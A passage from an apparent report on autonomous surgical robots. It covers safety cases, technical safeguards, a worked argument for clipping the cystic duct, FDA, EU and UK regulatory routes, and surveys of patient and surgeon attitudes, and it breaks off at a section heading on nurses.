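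There is little record of either method being used in surgery. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which funded York's earlier work, lists health projects on assistive robots and assisted living, but none on a surgical robot. The MammoBot work, also from York, provides the kind of hazard analysis a SACE case would need, but is not a full case. Published applications of SACE come from other fields. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (2024) describes its use for a robotic glovebox that handles nuclear material. *The challenges of assuring an eXtra Large Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* reports that the engineers struggled to find evidence of the method's use in real projects. However, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safe AI and autonomous systems guidance* describes both methods as in active use across several domains. A hospital that receives a SACE case for a surgical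 robot will still have few examples to compare it with.

### Technical safeguards and their limits

Force and speed limits reduce the harm that a robot can do by pushing or colliding, whether or not it has perceived the scene correctly. The dressing robot in *Hybrid Control Strategies*, for instance, monitors force and abandons the task if a garment stays snagged. But a surgical robot can mistakenly clip the main bile duct without using unusual force, so no force limit would prevent that error.

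A forbidden zone is a region that the controller blocks instruments from entering. It works well around bone. In soft tissue, the zone has to move with the anatomy, but *SurgAM* (2026) reports that even advanced surgical robots often rely on markers or a plan made before the operation. If the software mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct, it will also put the forbidden zone in the wrong place.

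Developers can have a robot stop when a scene looks unfamiliar. The surgical assistant in *SuFIA* (2024) hands control back to the surgeon when its vision software cannot find the object it needs. This does not help when the software confidently identifies the wrong object, for example by mistaking the main bile duct for the duct the surgeon means to cut. A more sensitive detector also raises more false alarms. If it checks the scene 100 times during an operation, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each time, there is a 63% chance of at least one needless interruption.

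An independent monitor is a separate program that stops the robot when it breaks a rule. The nuclear inspection robot that Abeywickrama and colleagues describe has such a monitor, which its developers verified using formal methods. The workshop's participants wanted tests to show that the AI and the safety system are independent. Two programs that share a camera can both fail because of one dirty lens. Chance and colleagues identify another problem, which is how to define correct behaviour so that the monitor can check for it. A monitor can check an arm's speed against a set limit, but to check the choice of duct, it would need its own way of recognising anatomy, which might fail in the same cases as the robot's.

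Formal verification uses mathematics to check every situation that a model of the software allows, instead of just a sample. It works well for rules about order, such as "never close the clip before approval", and can also handle probabilities. *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots* (Stefanakos, 2026) describes a home-care robot whose planner calculates how likely a route is to succeed before the robot sets off. If no route is safe enough, the robot can pause or ask the person to move. It still needs sensors to avoid collisions, because people do not always walk where the model predicts.

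Verifying the controller does not verify the learned perception software. Nobody can define mathematically what a cystic duct looks like in every patient, so there is no complete specification to check that software against. Researchers can prove narrower properties, such as that a network gives the same answer when an image is made very slightly brighter, but that answer may be wrong for both images.

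### A worked argument: clipping the cystic duct

Suppose a manufacturer claims "the robot clips the cystic duct only when the anatomy has been correctly identified". The conditions of use might be planned operations on adults without severe inflammation, with one endoscope and one software version. The surgeon dissects, and the robot places the clips.

"Correctly identified" needs a definition. Surgeons commonly use the critical view of safety. They clear the fat and scar around the duct and artery, free the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver, and check that only two structures enter the gallbladder. The claim then breaks down as follows:

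| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A view that meets the definition rarely leads to a clip on the wrong duct | Surgical records and recordings, including unusual ducts | Surgeons disagree about whether a view meets the definition |
| The software rarely approves an unsafe view | Recordings from several hospitals, with surgeons' independent judgements | Shadow or fat looks like cleared space |
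| The robot clips the structure that the software identified | Ex vivo and live-animal tests in which testers move the tissue after approval | The duct slips out of sight behind an instrument |
| The controller cannot close a clip without a current approval | Formal verification, and tests with deliberately faulty signals | The installed software differs from the verified model |
| Approval lapses when the view changes | Tests with staged bleeding, smoke and camera movement | The scene changes too gradually for the software to notice |
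| The robot can stop safely at any point | Interruptions before, during and after each clip | A half-closed clip has already damaged the duct |

The manufacturer can support the sub-claim about the controller very well, because it can prove that the robot clips only after the software reports a correct identification. But that report could be wrong, so the safety case also depends on how rarely the software approves an unsafe view, and this is its weakest part.

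Software that assesses the critical view of safety from surgical images is improving. *Surg-R1* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that also explains its reasoning, with accuracies of 92.5% and 87.4% on images from two outside hospitals. Other models often mistook shadow or dense fatty tissue for a cleared space. But accuracy combines needless refusals, which cause delay, with false approvals, which can cause injury. If only one image in ten showed a safe view, software that refused every time would be 90% accurate. The manufacturer therefore has to report false approvals separately.

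The acceptable rate of false approvals can be calculated from the rest of the safety case. Suppose a hospital accepts at most one wrong clip in 1,000 operations, the software meets a deceptive view in one operation in 20, and the surgeon stops half of the software's false approvals. The software may then approve at most 4% of deceptive views, since 1/20 × 4% × 1/2 = 1/1,000. By the 3/*n* rule, testers could show this without thousands of operations if the software approved none of about 75 deceptive views, each from a different patient.

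This saving justifies breaking the claim down, but it depends on two assumed numbers that need their own evidence. If the surgeon stopped no false approvals, the limit would fall to 2% and the testers would need 150 views. The surgeon may well stop fewer than half, because both surgeon and software look at the same picture and a fold of fat can mislead both. An X-ray of the bile ducts during the operation would be a better second check because it fails for different reasons.

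The manufacturer could also leave identification to the surgeon and claim only that "the robot clips only the structure that the surgeon has marked". The software would then have to track the mark as the tissue moves, and testers can measure how well it does this on pig organs. The surgeon could still mark the wrong duct, as can happen without a robot. For now, a manufacturer has a realistic chance of supporting only this narrower claim.

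### Confirmation bias

Critics object that the people who write a safety case usually want the robot to be found safe, so they start from that conclusion and collect evidence for it. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases* lists this confirmation bias among the published criticisms, along with poor guidance on building good arguments and a failure to capture uncertainty. In the clipping argument, a biased manufacturer could quote overall accuracy, test few inflamed gallbladders, assume that the surgeon catches most mistakes, and still have some evidence in every row of the table.

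Defenders reply that a written argument gives opponents something specific to attack. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides templates for "argument defeaters", which are reasons why part of the argument might fail. A reviewer of the software that approves the view might object that many test images came from the same few patients, that the surgeons saw the software's answer before giving their own, or that no test case had an unusual duct. The manufacturer has to answer each objection with evidence or narrow the claim.

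This reply works only if the reviewers are independent and can see the raw results, including the failures. The manufacturer should also state before testing how many false approvals would make it withdraw the claim. Without a safety case, the same bias would still affect which tests the manufacturer ran and reported, and it would be harder to spot. The criticism is therefore a better reason to pay for a hostile review than to abandon the safety case. A hospital can ask to see the objections the manufacturer could not fully answer, and should be suspicious if none concern how the software identifies the duct.

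## Getting regulatory authorisation

A regulator is the most important outside reviewer of a manufacturer's safety case because it can demand raw test results that a hospital will never see. Its authorisation allows the manufacturer to sell the robot for a stated use. The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* explains that the agency regulates devices and generally does not regulate the practice of medicine. An American surgeon may therefore use a robot in an operation that the FDA did not consider when it cleared the device, so the hospital still has to decide which operations to use the robot for.

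### The three American routes

US law puts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) or class III (high risk), and the class largely determines the route to market.

Most surgical robots take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer compares its robot with a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new robot is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the difference does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

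De Novo is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk and no suitable predicate. The FDA creates a category for it and sets "special controls", which are requirements specific to that category. Later manufacturers can use the first device as their predicate. Premarket approval is for high-risk devices. The manufacturer must show directly that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

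*Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation* (Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, 2025), a working draft by American surgeons, gives examples of each route. Maestro, a camera robot, went through 510(k). MIRA, a miniature robot for bowel surgery, and Versius, a robot for gallbladder removal, went through De Novo. An AI scanner that looks for cancer at the edges of removed breast tissue was under review for premarket approval, a route the surgeons describe as rare for AI surgical tools.

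The FDA attached special controls to the new device category it created for MIRA. According to Innolitics' *DEN230025*, a copy of the FDA's record, they include device-specific training, tests of whether people can use the robot's controls safely, and labelling with a detailed summary of the clinical results. The labelling must also state that nobody has evaluated the robot's effect on cancer outcomes such as survival, unless the FDA agrees to remove the statement. Any manufacturer that uses MIRA as its predicate must meet the same requirements. If an autonomous clipping robot went through De Novo, its special controls would also apply to later devices that use it as a predicate, so the FDA would need to get them right the first time.

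To try a risky robot on patients before authorisation, a manufacturer needs a separate permission, the investigational device exemption. A humanoid that only fetches supplies may not count as a medical device, because US law defines a device by its medical purpose. In that case, the FDA will not have reviewed it, and the hospital has to do all the checking.

### How added autonomy can change the route

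Agler warns manufacturers that a class II device may need premarket approval once they add autonomy. This could apply to a company that has FDA 510(k) clearance for an arm that applies clips while a surgeon controls every movement, and now wants the software to identify the cystic duct and clip it.

The old arm is a poor predicate for the new one because it never chose a duct, so its record cannot show how often software would choose the wrong one. That raises a different question of safety, which rules out 510(k). De Novo would remain possible if the FDA believed that special controls, such as a mandatory X-ray of the bile ducts before each clip, could keep the risk moderate. Otherwise the robot would be in class III and need premarket approval. A version that only placed the clip where the surgeon had marked would have a better chance of staying in 510(k), since its errors are easier to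 measure. The FDA would decide the actual case, but the company could ask in advance and, according to Agler's presentation, get written feedback in 70 days.

A function can move to an easier regulatory route once regulators understand its risks well enough to write controls for them, as happened with automated insulin dosing. Ordinary insulin pumps are class II devices, but in 2016 the FDA required premarket approval for one that adjusted its own background dose using a glucose sensor. In 2019 the agency used its De Novo process to create a class II category for dosing software.

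Autonomy does not always change the route to authorisation. Agler compares Maestro, which moves the camera itself, with software from Covidien that marks on the screen where an instrument left the camera's view but leaves a person to move the camera. The FDA cleared both through 510(k).

### The risks and evidence in the FDA's August presentation

Agler's talk in August 2026 listed six risks of autonomous devices. Automation bias, automation rejection and errors that take effect before anyone can stop them are three of them. The others are:

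- direct harm to the patient, such as uncontrolled bleeding
- failure to adapt to unusual anatomy or an unexpected change in the patient
- loss of situational awareness, because people who handle a device less also notice less about it and the patient

Agler listed several ways to address these risks: human factors testing, benchtop performance testing, animal studies, clinical studies, precision and accuracy testing, and algorithm validation. Human factors testing means watching typical users work with the device, often in a simulation, to see what mistakes they make.

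No single test covers all the risks. Benchtop tests on identical phantoms cannot reveal a failure to adapt, and validating an algorithm on recordings cannot show whether a surgeon stops paying attention after 20 uneventful operations. These tests only find risks, although the presentation calls them "mitigations". To reduce a risk, the manufacturer has to change the design, the conditions of use or the training.

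The presentation also explains that software for advising clinicians does not count as a device, and so does not need FDA review, only if it meets four conditions. One is that it does not process medical images. A program that highlights the cystic duct on the surgeon's video therefore needs authorisation even if the surgeon does all the cutting.

### The September draft guidance

On 24 September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit for robotically assisted surgical devices (FDA, *CDRH New*, 2026). It appears to be the agency's first formal guidance on the subject, more than 30 years after the first surgical robots.

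Kelly reports that the 50-page draft covers stability and latency, control of instrument motion and position, visualisation, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training. Latency is the delay between the movement of the surgeon's hand and that of the instrument. If an instrument is moving at 20 millimetres a second and the delay is 0.3 seconds, it travels 6 millimetres after the surgeon's hand stops, which may be far enough to reach the main bile duct.

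The FDA's draft recommendations exclude autonomous robots. According to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), they apply to teleoperated systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. They also exclude remote teleoperation, defined as operating from a console outside the patient's operating room. The FDA says some of the recommendations may be relevant to the excluded systems.

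How much help that is depends on the recommendation. Sterilising an arm is the same job whoever decides where the arm goes. In other areas, an autonomous robot would need further evidence that tests of a surgeon-controlled robot do not provide:

| Area in the draft | What a test of a surgeon-controlled robot can show | What an autonomous robot would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | How far the instrument travels after the surgeon stops | How long the software takes to react when tissue moves or bleeds |
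| Position control | Whether the tip goes where the surgeon directs it | Whether the software chose the right place |
| Visualisation | Whether the surgeon can see the tissue clearly | Whether the software still recognises the tissue through smoke |
| Clinical data | Whether surgeons can operate safely with the robot | How often surgeons rejected or corrected the robot's choices |
| Training | Whether surgeons can work the controls | Whether they notice a wrong choice in time to take over |

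For some robots, it is hard to tell whether the draft applies. Maestro works under a surgeon's supervision, which suggests that the draft covers it, but its camera arm moves by itself. A manufacturer adding a small autonomous function to a surgeon-controlled robot should ask the FDA which parts of the draft apply before designing its tests.

### Objections, priorities and the December workshop

RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance, align the draft with its other guidance, and address questions about animal testing and the evaluation of simulations. In a letter of 23 November, the Advanced Medical Technology Association, a trade body for device manufacturers, called for guidance that is more risk based and less prescriptive,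 according to Targeted News Service.

The request for a more risk-based approach is reasonable in principle, since a camera holder and a cutting arm do not need the same tests. The case for relaxing cybersecurity requirements is weaker if the robot receives software updates, because an attacker who tampered with one update could affect every hospital that installed it. A simulator can provide far more trials than a laboratory can run on pigs, but it covers only the problems its designers included, and they might not have thought of ports shifting, as they did in the humanoid's operations on pigs.

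The FDA intends to finish its guidance on surgical robots soon. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, include final guidance on surgical robots, final guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life, and a first draft of guidance on generative AI. The robot guidance has advanced quickly, since the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it only as "under construction". The priority list doesn't set deadlines, however, and the guidance on AI-enabled devices has been carried over from the year before. According to MedTech Dive, it has been a draft since January 2025, and the FDA had planned to finalise it in fiscal 2026 only if resources allowed.

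None of these priorities is guidance specifically on autonomous surgical robots. The FDA discussed them at a workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026. Its announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), invited manufacturers, clinicians, patients and the public to share their experience to help the agency weigh the benefits and risks of such robots. The topics included terminology, technical considerations and future policy, including for robots still in development. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* (2026) quotes the view that advances in several fields have accelerated robots' autonomous capabilities.

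The workshop gathered opinions and did not create requirements. Its focus on robots "designed to interact with patients" also makes it unclear whether robotic scrub nurses are included, since they interact mainly with the surgeon. Mistakes by these robots can still injure patients, so any eventual policy should cover robotic scrub nurses.

### Robots that use generative AI

Some experimental robots, such as the humanoid that cleared up a mock operating room, use a large language model to plan their actions. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices with generative AI, including agentic systems, which carry out tasks in several steps. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper is a framework for dialogue, not draft guidance or policy.

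The FDA is considering whether to evaluate generative AI devices partly as hospitals evaluate clinicians, by testing their competence. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the studies behind this idea. They propose licensing examinations, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting, on the grounds that generative AI is too broad and adaptable for current rules, which are designed for devices that do a fixed job.

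Supervised practice and re-evaluation would suit operating robots well. An examination is less convincing, because a robot that solves the examiners' problems may still fail at similar ones that a surgeon would manage. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports another objection, from lawyers who question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In the US, states license doctors.

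A robot's manufacturer may also lack control over the language model inside it, because the model's developer may be the one who changes it (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The FDA has suggested a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the agency confidential information about their models for its reviewers to consult. Taking part would not authorise a model for any medical use, and the robot's manufacturer would still have to show that the whole device was safe.

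### Approving software changes in advance

A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that improves with new data, this could mean repeated applications. Since the end of 2022, US law has therefore let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. If a later change follows the plan, the manufacturer can release it without another application.

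A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) has three parts, according to Guzman and colleagues: a description of the permitted changes, a protocol with the tests and pass marks for each, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) adds that the plan may need to include revised labelling and explain how the manufacturer will manage cybersecurity risks.

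A plan for a camera robot might allow the manufacturer to retrain the instrument tracker on recordings from more hospitals. The protocol could require the retrained tracker to lose track of the instrument no more often than the old one on 500 test recordings, including some with smoke. The manufacturer could not use such a plan to let the robot start pulling on tissue, because that is a new function with new risks.

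A sound protocol compares every new version with the one that the FDA originally reviewed, because small declines can otherwise add up. Suppose the first version keeps the instrument in view 95% of the time, and the protocol lets each version be up to one percentage point worse than the last. After ten updates, the figure could fall to 85% without the robot ever failing a test. Similarly, under US law, a competitor claiming equivalence may use only the originally authorised version as a predicate, not a version changed under the plan.

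Under advance approval, the FDA agrees to the method but does not check each update's results before release, so it relies on the manufacturer to run the tests honestly and choose realistic recordings. The plan also can't establish how an update will work with a particular hospital's endoscopes or habits. If the software depends on another company's language model, an unannounced change to that model may fall outside the plan. A hospital should ask for a summary of the plan, advance notice of each update and a way to return to the previous version if the hospital's own tests go badly.

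### Is equivalence an adequate test?

The argument over equivalence is older than autonomous surgery. The FDA cleared da Vinci as equivalent to keyhole instruments, although the robot put a computer between the surgeon and the patient. According to FDAnews' *FDA Workshop Examines RASD Challenges, Opportunities*, participants at a 2015 workshop generally agreed that the standard for new robots should not be too high. The urologist Vipul Patel worried that heavy regulation would hinder innovation.

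Supporters of the equivalence route can argue that it is stricter than its name suggests. The FDA may ask for animal or clinical data, and it can refuse a comparison that does not fit. Surgeons also have extensive experience with the predicate devices. MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* (2026), a trade guide, reports more than 3.1 million da Vinci operations in 2025. Supporters can add that requiring a full trial for every improved robotic arm would delay useful changes and protect few patients.

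But in all that experience, surgeons made the decisions. Guzman and colleagues argue that the existing routes are inadequate for technology that guides irreversible actions, because people may not have time to catch a mistake. They would require De Novo or premarket approval, with randomised trials, for anything that can start an irreversible action by itself.

The proposal's risk groups mix the danger of the operation with the robot's autonomy. It places MIRA and Versius in the highest-risk group even though surgeons control both, and Maestro in the middle group even though it moves its camera autonomously. The rarest injuries would also be hard to measure in a randomised trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a robot doubled the rate of major bile duct injury from 3 to 6 per 1,000, the trial would need about 7,800 patients in each trial group. Trials of a realistic size could still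 measure bleeding, reoperations and how often surgeons overruled the robot.

A chain of seemingly small changes can also lead to a robot that nobody has compared with the first device. One company might show that a camera arm that follows an instrument is equivalent to one controlled by a foot pedal. Another might show that an arm that picks its own view is equivalent to the first company's arm, and a third might add pulling tissue out of the way. The FDA can stop the chain wherever a new safety question arises, but this protection depends on its reviewers recognising when one does.

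It is not settled when a manufacturer must supply clinical data. In fiscal 2026, the FDA was still working on guidance about clinical data in 510(k) applications. *Commentors ask FDA to withdraw 510(k) and thermal effects guidances* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that industry asked the agency to withdraw three draft guidances on these applications, calling them too broad and in conflict with other guidance.

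Equivalence is a reasonable test for a function whose mistakes people can see and correct, provided the manufacturer also reports how often the software errs. Camera tracking mostly fits that description. Equivalence is not an adequate test for choosing which duct to clip, because no robot on the market has a record of making that choice. Most cleared robots lack clinical testing data, which is easier to accept when a surgeon makes every decision than it would be if the robot chose where to cut.

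### The European Union

In the EU, a surgical robot needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organisation called a notified body must first check the manufacturer's evidence. Class III, the highest of the regulation's four main risk classes, includes any powered treatment device with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient, such as a closed-loop system. A robot that recognised the cystic duct and clipped it without a surgeon's approval might well qualify, although the rule does not mention surgical robots.

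Europe also allows manufacturers to rely on data from an equivalent device, but only if the two devices are so similar in their technical, biological and clinical characteristics that no clinically significant difference in safety or performance would be expected. For class III devices, a manufacturer that relies on a competitor's product generally also needs a contract giving it access to the competitor's technical documents, and competitors have little reason to sign one.

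The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if a notified body has to assess the device. The manufacturer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a safe state. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system performs.

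The act does not require a person to approve each decision, so a robot could still make decisions delegated to it. But the act requires oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy, and a stop button is weak oversight if the robot can close a clip faster than a surgeon can react. For an irreversible cut, the natural way to comply is to have the surgeon approve it beforehand.

These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. In 2026 the EU postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, largely because the technical standards manufacturers were supposed to follow were not ready. Robots already on sale by then will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. A hospital buying a robot in 2027 may use it for ten years, so it should require the oversight functions in the purchase contract rather than wait for the law.

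In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the medical device rules so that most of the AI Act's high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices. Supporters want to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of paperwork. But patients would lose protection unless the device rules gained equally specific duties on human oversight.

The AI Act has its own version of advance approval. If a manufacturer describes future changes to a learning system in the original assessment, those changes do not count as substantial modifications and do not need a new assessment. A manufacturer selling in both markets could probably use much of the same testing protocol, but one regulator's acceptance of a plan does not bind the other.

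### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU law and lack the EU's newer closed-loop rule. The same autonomous robot could therefore fall into a lower class in Great Britain than in the EU. The British regulator, the MHRA, accepts many devices with a CE mark under transitional rules that it has proposed to make permanent. A device assessed in the EU can therefore often be sold in Great Britain as well. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

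The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The MHRA runs a programme called AI Airlock, in which manufacturers and regulators explore the problems of medical AI together, and in 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules.

Permission to sell a robot is separate from the NHS's decision to use it. *Robot-assisted surgery for soft tissue procedures* (2024), a draft from NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments, covered systems that surgeons control from a console. NICE proposed that hospitals could use five of these systems, including da Vinci and Versius, provided the hospitals collected further evidence. Hospitals could use an autonomous function on the same condition, but evidence about surgeon-controlled systems would not justify doing so.

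### Law, guidance and open questions

A manufacturer may depart from FDA guidance if it can satisfy the law in another way. Few do so without good reason, because the reviewers who wrote the guidance also read the application. Draft guidance carries less weight than final guidance because the FDA may change it after reading the comments.

| Status in December 2026 | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
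|---|---|---|---|
| Law in force | The device classes and routes to market; special controls; the power to approve change plans | The Medical Device Regulation | The 2002 regulations in Great Britain; EU device rules in Northern Ireland |
| Law that applies later | None specific to surgical robots | AI Act duties for medical devices, from 2 August 2028 | None specific to surgical robots |
| Final guidance | Change plans for AI-enabled devices | Joint advice from 2025 on how the device rules and the AI Act fit together | MHRA advice on software and AI |
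| Drafts and proposals | Surgeon-controlled robots; managing AI-enabled devices; the discussion paper on generative AI | Moving medical devices out of the AI Act's direct duties | Permanent acceptance of CE marks |
| Undecided | What evidence an autonomous surgical robot needs, and when equivalence is enough | Whether the closed-loop rule covers a robot that recognises and cuts tissue | Whether medical AI will get rules of its own |

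## Getting the agreement of patients and staff

A regulator's authorisation lets a hospital buy a robot, but the surgeon still needs each patient's consent before using it, and the hospital needs staff who are willing to work with it. Most surveys of patients and the public concern robots that a surgeon controls, and only a few cover robots that make some decisions themselves.

### Three recent studies of patients and the public

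The most relevant evidence comes from *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (Wu, Varnado and colleagues, 2026), for which researchers interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. 56% were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have an operation in which a robot performed some actions without the surgeon's control. With so few people, the true share could be from about 42% to 69%, even if the 50 were typical patients. They may not have been typical, since the team contacted 572 people to find them. The interviewers also described some benefits of such robots before asking the questions.

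Willingness fell when the questions became more specific, to 43% if the robot controlled the instruments (46% in the paper's abstract) and 14% if it made decisions that could leave the patient disabled. Clipping the cystic duct seems to count as controlling the instruments, but if the robot's software also chooses which duct to clip, that decision could cause a serious injury. A hospital therefore cannot treat the 56% as support for such a robot.

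All 50 expected the surgeon to be in the room. Many also saw advantages in a robot. One man, whose operation had been the fifth or sixth on the surgeon's list that day, liked the idea of a robot that would not get tired.

*Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery* (Shen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a much larger sample of 1,221 Americans online and paid them 25 cents each. Respondents were less positive about autonomous robots than about robots that the surgeon controls or systems that only guide the surgeon. The survey had no category for a robot that clips a duct while a surgeon supervises, which is the kind a hospital is likely to consider first. The answers also date from October 2020, before most of the experiments on autonomous surgery.

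Shen and colleagues conclude that views on safety and reliability drive people's attitudes, but their evidence for this is weak. Questions meant to measure the same opinion should get similar answers, but the safety questions scored 0.22 for consistency and the reliability questions 0.26. A score of 1 would be perfect, and the team counted anything below 0.5 as low. The paper is also inconsistent about delays, since the abstract plays down their importance but they are the strongest influence in the statistical model.

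*Public Perceptions and Determinants of Preference for Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (Elhadi, Abdullahi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 508 adults in the United Arab Emirates about surgeon-controlled robots. A third preferred robot-assisted surgery, half preferred traditional surgery and the rest had no preference. The most common worry, shared by 71%, was that the robot would malfunction. The team recruited people in hospitals and shopping malls and through social media, and 79% had a degree, so the results may not apply to the whole country.

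Before these studies, in 2017, the European Commission asked 27,901 people in 28 countries how they would feel about a robot operating on them. *Do People Trust in Robot-Assisted Surgery?* (Torrent-Sellens, Jiménez-Zarco and Saigí-Rubió, 2021) reports that only about 5% had used a robot at work and 8% at home.

### Liking, willingness and understanding

People can admire surgical robots without wanting one to operate on them. In *Medical students' perceptions and curriculum preferences for robotic surgery in Oman*, 67% of students thought robotic surgery was more precise than traditional surgery, but fewer than 9% would choose it for themselves in most or all cases. People can also accept a robot without understanding what it does. Watkins, Skaggs and Mikhail (2026) surveyed 116 spine patients in Los Angeles for *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery*, and 69% thought a robot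 could perform most or all of the operation, although current spine robots mainly help to plan and align screws.

| Study | Liking | Willingness | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 50 American patients | Many expected more precision and less tired surgeons | 56% highly willing | Not tested |
| Elhadi and colleagues, 508 adults in the Emirates | 61% thought robots more precise than surgeons | 33% preferred a robot; 31% would refuse one even if there were no other treatment | 38% knew that a surgeon operates the arms from a console |
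| Watkins and colleagues, 116 American spine patients | 65% expected more accuracy | 16% preferred a robot; 73% had no preference | 69% thought a robot could do most or all of the surgery |

Better understanding does not necessarily make people want a robot. In the Emirates survey, 35% of those who understood the robot preferred it, compared with 32% of the others. The difference in opposition was larger: 42% of those who understood the robot chose traditional surgery, compared with 55% of those who did not. The survey cannot show whether learning about robots reduces opposition or whether people who are less opposed learn more.

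A correct understanding of surgical robots is also becoming harder to define. Elhadi and colleagues accepted only the answer that a surgeon operates the robot's arms from a console. That is right for da Vinci but wrong for Maestro, whose camera arm can move by itself while the surgeon stands beside the patient. *Teach Me How to Learn* (2023) cites a survey in which 88% of 264 people "mistakenly" believed that partly autonomous surgery was already happening. Robots that mill bone and harvest hair follicles were already on the market, so some of those people may have been right. Future Medicine's *Three Years to Redundancy?* could add to the confusion by stating that surgeons wholly operate all robots in surgical care, which overlooks the same machines. A hospital should therefore ask patients about the robot it plans to use rather than about robots in general.

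### Why willingness is not calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches a particular robot's reliability at a particular task. Wu and colleagues asked about semi-autonomous robots in general, so nobody can tell whether 56% is too high or too low. If the robot were SRT-H, which its developers have tested only on pig organs outside the body, every willing patient would be too trusting, but many of the unwilling patients might be too wary of a well-tested camera robot.

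To test whether trust is calibrated, researchers could tell one group that a robot had clipped the wrong duct once in 100 operations, and another group that it had done so once in 10,000. If both groups were equally willing to accept the robot, their trust would not depend on how reliable it was. *From Assistance to Autonomy* describes a planned experiment in which Romanian adults will judge facial surgery as the AI takes on more of the decisions. A similar experiment could vary the error rate.

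Patients cannot inspect a robot's test results in detail, so they mostly rely on the surgeon's judgement. Patients in Nashville said they would be more likely to accept a robot if their surgeon recommended it or explained it thoroughly. When Watkins and colleagues asked patients to choose between two operations that were identical except that one used a robot, each offered by a surgeon they trusted, most had no preference. *Robots for surgeons?* (Szabó, Őrsi and Csukonyi, 2024), an online survey of 197 mostly young people, found that those who believed the surgeon was competent with the robot were more willing to accept it.

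Patients can reasonably rely on the surgeon if the surgeon's trust in the robot matches its reliability. But a surgeon can have an excellent record of removing gallbladders by hand and know little about how often the software picks the wrong duct. The surgeon may also have seen only the manufacturer's demonstrations, or work in a hospital that has paid a great deal for the robot and wants to use it. Surgeons who recommend a robot should therefore be able to tell the patient how often it has failed and how they know.

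If patients trust the robot because they trust the surgeon, a robot failure can also damage their trust in the surgeon. In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a paper for the American surgical society SAGES, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) warn that harm from an AI error could permanently reduce trust in the clinician and the health system.

### What surgeons want

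Surgeons mostly want better information while they keep control of the operation. Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026), in *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, asked surgeons to rate possible uses of AI during operations. They rated guidance on anatomy highest and guidance on decisions among the lowest. Few surgeons used such software routinely. *Robotic vs. laparoscopic surgery at the operational level* (2025) reports that 20 of 55 members of SAGES's robotics committee chose AI navigation or guidance as the new function they most wanted. Committee members are probably keener on robots than most surgeons, and 80% of them worked in academic hospitals.

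This preference is riskier than it sounds, because automation bias could lead a surgeon to follow software that highlights the wrong duct. A hospital that gives surgeons the function they most want still needs strong evidence that the software identifies anatomy correctly.

The best evidence on surgeons' views of autonomous robots comes from a small set of interviews. *Surgeon Attitudes Toward AI-Enhanced Robotic Surgery* reports interviews with 25 Iranian surgeons, who supported assistance and shared control but were sceptical of robots working unsupervised. They also worried about losing their skills and about who would be liable for the robot's mistakes.

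Surgeons' agreement should therefore depend on what "shared control" means for the particular robot. Before agreeing to use a clipping robot, a surgeon could reasonably insist on choosing the duct, approving each clip and being able to stop the arm without looking away from the screen. The surgeon should also be free to finish by hand without having to justify it to management afterwards. A hospital that treats every override as a failure to use its expensive robot will discourage surgeons from overriding it when they should.

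Training is another condition. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest certifying surgeons for specific AI tools, because practice with the controls does not teach them when the software is likely to be wrong. For a clipping robot, the training could include recordings in which the software marked the wrong structure with high confidence.

### What nurses want

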